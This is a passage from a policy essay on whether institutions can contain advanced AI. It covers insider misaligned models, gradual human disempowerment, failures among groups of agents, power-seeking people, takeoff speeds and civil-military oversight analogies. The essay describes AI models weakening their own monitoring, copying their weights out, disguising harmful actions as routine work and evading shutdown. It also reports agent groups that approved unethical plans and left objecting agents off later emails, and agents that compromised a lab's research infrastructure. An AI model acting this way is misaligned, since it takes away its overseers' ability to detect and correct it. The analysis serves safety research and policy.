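In that fast case, Christiano expected much the same problems to arise inside an AI laboratory before AI had spread widely. Suppose training leaves a model with an aim its developer did not intend, but the model behaves well in every test. The company uses it for research, where it writes code, runs experiments and perhaps reviews other models' output. This work requires access to the company's systems, which the model gradually uses to pursue its own aim. It might weaken the monitoring software, bias the research meant to detect models like itself, or influence how the company trains its successor. It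 might also copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside the company.

Institutions have to act before a copy of the model gets outside the company, because shutting down the original would then no longer solve the problem. They also have to act before the model controls the monitoring, which is the company's main way of finding out that there is a problem.

Shah and colleagues plan for this case. Their first line of defence is to train an aligned model. Their second is to assume that this has failed and treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. To get past these controls, the agent would have to do its damage through actions that look like ordinary work to every monitor and every person who approves its changes. However, the plan covers systems that match or exceed the top 1 per cent of skilled adults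 at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later research, so they do not offer it as a defence against the superhuman agent.

A government would want to know when such a model was escaping its operator's control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. It proposes seven indicators, including scheming, deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. All seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or products in use, and some models have circumvented shutdown mechanisms. The paper then grades such observations on a warning scale from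 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. At level 5, corrective measures have stopped working.

However, the levels rise only when somebody notices an incident. A clumsy model would raise them quickly, but one that schemed well would leave them low, and officials might mistake the low level for evidence of safety. Christiano saw a related problem in competent management, since a company that promptly fixes every small failure may never experience a medium-sized one, so nothing prompts anyone to prepare for the large one. This is a good reason to make companies report near misses, including those they have already fixed.

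### Slow loss of human influence

On the slow path, people gradually lose the ability to correct AI systems, without any system having to rebel. Christiano observes that it is easier to pursue a goal one can measure. A police force can lower its crime figures by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints, and an automated system that searches a huge number of strategies for lowering the figures will find plenty of the second kind. For a while people notice and improve the measure. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for them to correct, so they give that job to AI systems that also have measurable goals. Christiano doubts that everybody would agree at any one moment that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

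*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why institutions might fail to correct the drift. People deliberately steer economies and governments by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But economies and governments also serve people because they depend on human participation. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the total. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does all this work more cheaply, people lose much of their influence even if nobody takes away their rights.

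The steps might go as follows. Firms hand decisions to AI because their competitors have. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and the government comes to depend on taxes from AI profits. It has less reason to please its citizens, as has often happened in states that rely on oil revenue. It automates its police and army, which removes the officers who might have refused an order. Elections could continue throughout but have less and less effect.

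One institution cannot easily make up for another's failure. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but it also makes citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Institutions can act usefully only while governments and firms still need people. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that "the ship has sailed" once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then the system could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change, and almost everyone active in the world, counting AI systems, would oppose the reversal.

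Kulveit and colleagues want governments to start by measuring the problem, for example by tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make. Governments could then require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more a firm gains by evading it. If AI were cheaper and better than the alternative, finance directors would look for loopholes even if the AI itself did nothing to evade the limits. A country that adopts strict limits alone may also fall behind the others. The researchers say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

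Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this literature leaves out society's reactions. Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group model the feedback that makes risks worse but ignore the feedback that would hold them back, such as political conflict and organised resistance. People act on what they believe about a technology, just as customers who believe a sound bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause upheaval before the technology arrived.

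The criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that pressure from one part of society would weaken resistance in the others. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, but in her account the state responds with more of it. Neither gives much attention to cases where resistance succeeds, as it did when governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. Jedlička gives a reason to expect more turning points than the smooth decline suggests, and each would be an opportunity for institutions to act, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed against AI.

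The path described so far involves no misaligned agent, but the second half of Christiano's essay introduces one. Training may produce systems that seek influence and, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, behave well while institutions are strong. Society comes to rely on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack then gives the influence-seeking systems a reason to stop cooperating. The slow path can therefore end in a sudden catastrophe. A safeguard such as keeping hospitals and power stations able to run without AI does little against a takeover today, but it could determine whether people survive one later. Christiano warns that keeping this independence from AI might be very expensive.

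### Failures between agents that each seem acceptable

Großmann argued in November 2026 that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. If a developer shows that a model is safe alone and a customer then sets fifty copies to work together, somebody has to show that the group is safe too. The same is true when that group deals with other groups, with people and with institutions. In one set of simulations he cites, pressure to conform drove a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each held by default.

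*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more practical experiment. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to an "AI organisation" of agents with different roles and a shared goal. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal, and each drew on a case in which an American federal agency had taken action against a company. One asked how a regional bank could increase its profits, based on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had increased its own through discriminatory lending and later paid a large settlement. In the group version, AI managers, specialists and interns emailed one another until one of them wrote the proposal. The single agent had to imagine a similar discussion before writing.

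The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles to attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. Running these programs on new data showed how much misinformation they recommended and how many sepsis cases they missed. An AI grader scored the proposals on business value and ethics, judging ethics by the published principles on which Anthropic trains its Claude models.

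Groups of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ethics scores were lower by about 0.48 in the consultancy tasks and about 0.15 in each software task. Single agents refused the consultancy work more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but about 78 per cent of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed them. Human raters scored 74 proposals without knowing which came from groups, and found a somewhat smaller gap in the same direction.

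Transcripts suggest how the groups went wrong. A manager divided the job, and an agent that handled only financial projections did not consider whom the plan might hurt. Agents that raised ethical concerns were left off later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself but approved the strategy anyway. This case matters for separation of duties because review by a second agent did not stop the strategy. Simple measures that added review did not close the gap.

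The effect varies a good deal between models. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank to about 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed the same in the news task. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini handled the group format badly. All five models date from 2025, so these gap sizes may not apply to current systems.

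Großmann admits that the studies he relies on use different notions of alignment, and that none of them shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies therefore cannot prove that aligned agents can form a misaligned group. But they support a narrower claim that is still useful to a regulator: a test of one agent may not predict how a team of the same agents will behave. The agents in Shen's experiment wrote unethical business plans, which is far from a catastrophe.

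The same kind of failure could become catastrophic only where people cannot easily reverse it. Kasirzadeh points to financial markets, where a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses, and to power grids, where one failed station can overload the next. The last reliable chance to act comes when an operator decides to connect a group of agents to something the group could badly damage. At that point, somebody can test the whole group, limit what it may do in total, and name a person responsible for it. A fast enough automatic halt may provide a second chance.

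The agents don't need a plan for getting past the ordinary checks, because each agent passes its own checks. A misaligned agent in the group would have an even easier time if the other agents tended to go along with it. In the July 2026 incident, one agent recorded its reasoning as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", according to METR's investigation, which Großmann quotes.

### People who want power

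An agent without money or legal rights could get both from a person who has them. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights out of the company, which combines misalignment with misuse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count recruiting human help as one sign of unauthorised resource acquisition. An official or executive who wants more power could also make the first move by giving an agent access that the rules forbid. Each could then help the other past checks that neither could pass alone, and the person may learn only afterwards that the agent had other aims.

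In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the debate about rogue systems has distracted people from a more basic danger. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give enormous power to anyone who used it, including a doomsday cult. Developers can train models to refuse a cult's requests, but others can undo the training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly released model much more helpful for dangerous biology.

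Nielsen considers institutions the sceptics' best reply. Governments can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and investigate people who seem to be planning an attack. Societies have mostly dealt with new technologies this way, responding to problems as they arise. Nielsen worries that ASI might improve faster than institutions adapt. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake doesn't show that institutions will be late this time, but screening clearly has to be in place before a dangerous order arrives. Once in place, it works the same way whether a cultist or an AI agent placed the order.

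Seizing a country is different because it has always required the cooperation of many people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and that governments have to take this into account. A leader with automated forces would not face that constraint. But that leader would also have dismissed the people who could have checked whether the automated forces were loyal, so an AI-assisted coup could give a misaligned system a chance to take control itself.

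Institutions can still act while the leader, or the agent, needs other people's consent. Suppose five people must approve before any AI system gets control of weapons, and each has a one-in-five chance of going along with a plot. If their decisions are independent, all five will agree about three times in 10,000, and each refusal gives somebody a chance to report the attempt. But their decisions are not independent if all five owe their jobs to the same chief executive. To get past this safeguard, an agent would have to deceive or win over all five, or find someone with the authority to act alone.

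### The last useful step on each path

| Path | Last step for an institution | Safeguard at that step | What the agent would have to do | How well it might hold, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover (decisive; misalignment) | The decision to train the system | Limits on training, with monitoring of hardware | Nothing, because it does not exist yet | Fairly well if states enforce it, since only people can cheat; isolation after training is much weaker |
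| Misaligned model inside its developer (usually decisive; misalignment) | Before it can copy itself out or control its own monitoring | Permission limits, separation of duties, reports of near misses | Make harmful actions pass for ordinary work | Reasonably near human level, then less as the model outgrows those who check it |
| Slow loss of influence (accumulative; structural) | While firms and governments still need people | Limits on AI authority and ownership, taxes, measures of human influence | Be cheaper and better than people | Uncertain: there are many chances to act, but firms and rival states gain by evading the limits |
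| Failures between agents (accumulative; structural) | When an operator connects the group to something it could badly damage | Tests of the whole group, total limits, automatic halts | Nothing deliberate, since each agent passes its own check | Well if somebody tests the group, poorly if they test only the model |
| People who want power (either type; misuse, often with misalignment) | While the plan still needs other people's consent or controlled materials | Approval by several independent people, downstream defence | Win over or deceive enough people, or find one who can act alone | Well while approvals are independent; it fails once automated forces replace the people |

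Institutions can do something useful on every path, including those that most worry critics of containment, but they usually have to do it early. On the first two paths, they have to act before the agent has shown that it is dangerous, when a safeguard is hardest to justify to the people paying for it.

### Which paths the audit and licence would touch

The imagined law applies only to release, so it would come too late to stop a sudden takeover that begins during training or internal use. It could prevent a sudden takeover only if the system had to be released to reach the infrastructure it would take over, and the authority refused to approve the release.

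For the same reason, institutions can do little about a misaligned model inside the company. An auditor who inspects the safety records before a release might find that staff had skipped reviews, or that an internal model had approved changes to its own monitoring, but this would be luck, because the audit is meant for something else.

The law does little to address the slow loss of human influence, because the authority judges one model at a time. A thousand models could each qualify for a licence and together displace most human work. The authority could attach conditions to a licence, such as a ban on use in policing, but it would need a legal basis to consider effects on society that no single model causes.

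Current law has auditors test single agents, but failures between agents arise in groups, which customers usually assemble after release. A legislature could partly fix this by requiring auditors to test groups as well. Auditors could never test every arrangement, but they might not need to. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations of agents that differed in size, roles and structure, and found that the gap between groups and single agents did not depend strongly on these features. If that holds for newer models, an auditor could learn quite a lot from a modest sample.

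The law would be most effective against outsiders who want to misuse a model. The authority could refuse to license a model that gave criminals dangerous help, or restrict it to vetted users. But Großmann describes a small hacking group that works its way through an unfamiliar system using a series of answers from a model, each harmless enough for a well-behaved model to give. Those best placed to misuse a powerful model are also not outsiders, but the executives who have it before release and the government that issues the licence, which could easily exempt its own armed forces.

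## How much time would institutions have?

Institutions mostly learn from failures. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within an hour. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. This worked because the losses were survivable and the markets had not changed much before the rules took effect. If trading programs had become a thousand times more capable while regulators were investigating, the curbs might have dealt with a problem that no longer mattered.

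Much of the disagreement between the two camps therefore comes from their expectations about takeoff speed. People who expect AI to improve slowly think society can correct its mistakes as it goes, as it did with earlier technologies. Those who expect a fast takeoff think society will have little or no chance to learn from its mistakes before it makes one that nobody can correct.

### Slow, fast and discontinuous takeoff

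In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* instead calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be fast by today's standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year and the world economy now grows by about 3 per cent. Christiano expected a slow takeoff of this kind, with weaker AI systems transforming the economy before the strongest ones arrived.

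The two measures can give different results. A company could build a superintelligence in a year when economic output hardly changed. The design of a safeguard depends on how much time and warning people get. A slow takeoff leaves time to pass a law, watch it fail and amend it. A fast one is over within months or a few years, but each model is only somewhat better than the last, so people who look for dangerous abilities can see them coming. In a discontinuous takeoff, ability jumps far above the earlier trend, so the last safe model gives little warning of the next one.

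### Why the effects of AI might be slow

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and diffusion, which is the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They accept that methods can improve suddenly but expect diffusion to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity, which brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

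Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as scoring defendants for the risk of reoffending, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The need to practice in the real world also limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero mastered games such as chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers could not safely make each round of practice much larger than the last.

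Narayanan restated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote in Seoul in July 2026. The slowest stage is adaptation, in which organisations rebuild their work around a technology, and Narayanan thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering. Narayanan also presented measurements by a Princeton team, in which accuracy rose dramatically over about two years of model releases but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings and can tell when it has failed.

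In the keynote, Narayanan says the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors that do the same. Narayanan takes this possibility seriously but doubts that one milestone would change everything. A company might announce self-improvement when it had only automated a search for small adjustments, which is far from replacing the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. A breakthrough in a laboratory also would not shorten a clinical trial that takes 10 to 15 years.

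This is a good reason to expect hospitals and law courts to change slowly, but it offers much less protection against a dangerous agent. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI. They had human attackers in mind, but the same is true of a misaligned model inside its developer, because only one organisation has to adopt the model and its developer already has.

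### Why a takeoff inside a laboratory might be fast

The AI Futures Project bases its case on one adopter of AI, the AI laboratories themselves. In 2025 its forecasters expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. The usual barriers to diffusion are all weakest in these laboratories, which face little regulation, employ people unusually good at using AI, and get each new model first. A superintelligence built this way could then help remove barriers elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

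The forecasters also think the boldest adopters determine how quickly AI spreads. They cite a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in one year. They think self-driving cars have taken two decades to develop because the software needed so much data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, they point out, so future systems may need far less data.

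None of this requires a sudden jump in AI progress. The forecasters agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the automation of AI research will increase gradually, but an exponential curve is gradual too. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

Both camps could be right, because they are measuring different things. AI capabilities inside a few companies could grow enormously in two years while most hospitals carried on much as before. Slow diffusion would then give institutions decades to deal with the gradual loss of human influence, which would require AI to replace most workers, but almost no extra time to deal with a misaligned model inside the company that developed it.

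### How much AI speeds up AI research

Adoption inside the laboratories has been very quick. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 days for every human working day. OpenAI judged that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

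The change at Anthropic has been similar. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

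More code does not necessarily mean better models, so an outside estimate of how fast the models improve is more useful. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders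 cannot check how METR reached that judgement.

Commentators disagree about where this leads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It argues that improvement can run away only if models can produce their successors in a closed loop, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop does not lose efficiency as it runs.

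The loop was not closed in 2026. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judged the results, and agents had needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once models wrote so much of the code. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps that do not speed up limit the speed of the whole process. If AI did four-fifths of research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast. This may help explain how Anthropic could get eight times as much code but only about twice the progress.

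But the remaining work may also take less time than before. It is largely judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run, and models are getting better at that too. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked various models what they would do next. A separate model, which could see how each session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's suggestion higher in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test with moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

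METR also found that models were weak at judgement in November 2026. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A doubling of pace is therefore evidence of acceleration, but one doubling is consistent with both a runaway loop and a lossy one. A second doubling, while people still make most of the judgements, would be hard to reconcile with a lossy loop.

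### Task length and adoption

METR also measures the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) reports that in its original data this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic says it has more recently doubled about every four months. Anthropic's models could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that.

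Forecasters have struggled to keep up. In January, Cotra predicted that the figure would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, the best model was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra felt the prediction was much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than the lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about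 two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The early part of Anthropic's series includes some of this easier range.

Outside the laboratories, the evidence is mixed. Programmers made about one billion code submissions on the platform GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic reports, they and their agents were making 275 million a week. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan cite the commentator Derek Thompson, who observed that economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These economic conditions are roughly what we would expect if AI diffuses slowly, while the laboratories' figures roughly match what the AI Futures Project predicted for laboratories.

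### A toy calculation

In a simple model, AI capability doubles every *d* months and an institution takes *L* months to respond to a problem, so capability grows by a factor of 2 to the power *L/d* before the response is complete. The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and many of its duties began later. The other response times in the table are only illustrations.

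| Time to respond | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (emergency restriction) | 1.03 times | 1.05 times | 1.08 times |
| 3 months (audit) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months (new rule under existing powers) | 2 times | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 40 months (new law) | About 10 times | About 50 times | 1,024 times |

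If capability is measured by how long an agent's tasks would take a person, a tenfold rise would move an agent from 12-hour tasks to tasks of about three working weeks. After a 1,024-fold rise, it could do tasks of about six working years.

The growth depends only on the ratio of *L* to *d*. With capability doubling every four months, halving the institution's response time from 40 months to 20 cuts the growth from 1,024-fold to 32-fold. Halving the speed of AI development has the same effect. If progress instead doubled in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the tenfold growth in the slowest case would become about a hundredfold.

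Institutions would have even less time if capability growth accelerated. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before. Even an infinite number of doublings would then take only 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The first ten would take about 26 months, the next ten about nine, and the ten after that about three. A law proposed at the start that took 40 months to come into force would do so just as capability became infinite. In reality, shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would interrupt the series at some point before then. Still, most of the growth would come near the end, so an institution that waited for unmistakable evidence of a takeoff would have very little time left to act.

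The model leaves out a lot. It treats capability as a single number, although an agent may improve quickly at programming and slowly at deception. A thousandfold increase in task length doesn't mean a thousandfold increase in danger. The speed of development is also partly a choice. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

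The model also assumes that institutions stay as slow as they are now. AI could help an authority draft rules, read safety records and test software. If it sped up institutions as much as it sped up developers, the ratio of *L* to *d* would not change, but that seems unlikely to happen by itself. Amdahl's law limits legislatures too, because they spend much of their time on hearings, votes and negotiations that nobody wants a machine to conduct. As Anthropic puts it, more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". A public authority would probably also use older models than the companies it oversees. AI is more likely to shorten an audit from three months to two weeks than to shorten the time a law takes from 40 months to six.

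### Which safeguards can wait

Some safeguards have to exist before a takeoff begins. A limit on training is useless after the training has finished, and governments cannot track specialised chips they never registered. Measures to keep power-grid controls off shared networks, screening of DNA orders, and the legal power to order a halt must also be in place beforehand. Several of these safeguards need equipment or international agreement, which nobody can produce in two weeks.

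Institutions can hold other measures in reserve until an event triggers them. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then restored the service with significant restrictions. On 7 August, the company confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power it gave to one category of training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent.

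Few legislatures could match that speed, but the example also shows two limits. Computing power for the same kind of work on other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall, so a quick restriction on one model may mostly move the work to another. And OpenAI could act quickly in August partly because it had already decided what would count as a critical ability. Such a trigger depends on accurate measurement, which is becoming more difficult, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The time people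 take to notice a problem, as in the July incident at OpenAI, adds to the time they take to respond.

A third group of safeguards depends on years of practice. A government can create an accident investigation board in a day, but its investigators must study many failures before they can reliably recognize a doctored record. Courts must decide cases before companies can predict who will be liable for what. International inspection probably takes the longest to develop. Anthropic points out that verification systems such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build, because they needed trust as well as infrastructure.

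Work on present products may help institutions prepare for superhuman agents. Auditors who examine customer-service agents today will make mistakes that cost a company some refunds, and they can correct them. If auditing starts only when models are dangerous, auditors will make their first mistakes on those models.

### Does a fast takeoff make institutions useless?

If AI could go from human level to far beyond it in a few months, institutions would need to prepare before the takeoff begins. In the toy calculation, an institution that does nothing until then, and then needs three years, would act too late to help. The faster the takeoff, the more the outcome depends on the rules, equipment and trained people already in place, since there will be no time to add more. The AI Futures Project argues for early preparation even if the crisis is decades away, and compares it to prescribing antibiotics,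 which doctors would have had to do more sparingly decades ago to avoid today's resistant bacteria.

A serious weakness of rules made in advance is that their drafters have not yet seen the failure. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. With a four-month doubling time, a law that named particular abilities or tests could be out of date before it came into force. In a related objection, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that precautionary restrictions need a stronger justification than ordinary rules, because they limit people's activity before any harm has appeared, and the harm may never take the expected form.

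This objection is stronger against some rules than others. Keeping grid controls off shared networks also protects against human hackers, so a country would lose little by doing it even if AI improved slowly. A ban on training large models would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be decades away. It makes sense for governments to adopt the first kind of measure now and prepare the second kind in detail, with the legal powers and inspectors ready, so that they could bring it into force within weeks.

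That plan relies on warning signs, so it suits a fast takeoff better than a discontinuous one. If ability jumps far beyond the trend, no earlier model will have shown those signs. A trigger based on the computing power used in training would still work, because an authority can measure computing power before anyone knows what the model can do. But it is a crude substitute, since better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing power.

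The imagined licensing law would work fairly well in a slow takeoff. The authority could refuse a licence, learn from the cases it got wrong and ask the legislature for changes. In a fast takeoff, an ability threshold that covered only the most dangerous models when the law was drafted might cover nearly every model by the time the law took effect, and the authority would receive far more applications than its auditors could handle. By the end of a three-month audit, the developer would already have a better model internally, perhaps a more capable agent that the law did not cover at all.

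A legislature could prepare for this by letting the authority change the threshold without a new law, keeping auditors inside companies, and making every licence expire after a few months. It would also have to decide what happens when an audit runs late. If developers could release the model anyway, the law would have little practical effect during a fast takeoff. Requiring them to wait would let an overwhelmed authority slow releases even when it couldn't understand each model in time. This requirement would cost developers a great deal of money, and they would press the government to change it when it was most useful.

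## What do human institutions that oversee more capable agents show?

People who expect institutions to cope with AI often point out that overseers have rarely been the most capable people involved. Presidents who never served in uniform command generals, and jurors with no medical training decide whether a surgeon was negligent. If greater ability were enough to escape control, most countries would have military governments. Overseers have also sometimes lost control, and these failures are at least as useful for judging AI because they show what an agent needs to escape.

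### The principal-agent problem

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want something else. "Agent" here means anyone who acts for someone else, such as a general or a company. For example, a homeowner who hires a roofer cannot see most of the work. If the roof leaks three years later, the cause may be cheap nails or an unusual storm, so paying the roofer only for good results doesn't work well.

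A detailed contract helps, but nobody can write down what the roofer should do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that research on such incomplete contracts is a useful framework for understanding AI alignment. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the economists' approach to AI agents that work for people or for other AI agents. It calls the gap between what the principal intended and what the system did "agency loss", and its main example is scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals.

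### How overseers have managed

Armed forces are the hardest human institution to oversee, because the agent has the weapons. Feaver (1996) asks in *The Civil-military Problematique* how a military can be strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and still do only what they authorise. The classic answer was professional norms. The political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a bargain in which officers stay out of politics and, in return, run military operations without interference (Blankshain, 2020, *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*).

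*Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) puts more weight on monitoring and punishment. It argues that officers decide whether to obey partly by judging whether civilians will catch and punish them if they don't. Disobedience here includes stalling and leaking to the press. President Truman was unpopular when he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, a hero, during the Korean War. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, reports Feaver's view that the dismissal led officers to expect punishment for the rest of the Cold War.

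That expectation weakened in the 1990s. According to Owens's account of Feaver, civilians monitored the armed forces closely, but officers doubted that President Clinton would punish anyone. General Colin Powell defeated Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, which *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) treats as a clear case of insubordination. Monitoring is evidently not much use to overseers who cannot risk acting on the findings.

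Divided powers and control of money also restrain the American military. The president commands it, but Congress decides its size and equipment, and the Senate confirms senior appointments. But Blankshain cites research by Deborah Avant, who found that splits among civilians can make the military less responsive, and officers tend to side with whichever branch favours their own views.

Central banks are an easier case because legislators can set them a goal whose result everyone sees, even though few legislators could check their forecasts. In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England must write a public letter to the government whenever inflation misses the 2 per cent target by more than one percentage point. Governors also serve fixed terms, so a government can eventually replace them. Germany's government could not do this in 1923, because Rudolf Havenstein, the president of the Reichsbank,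 held office for life and a law of 1922 had made the bank independent. He printed money to cover the government's deficits until the currency was almost worthless, refused to resign, and died in office just as a new currency was ending the inflation.

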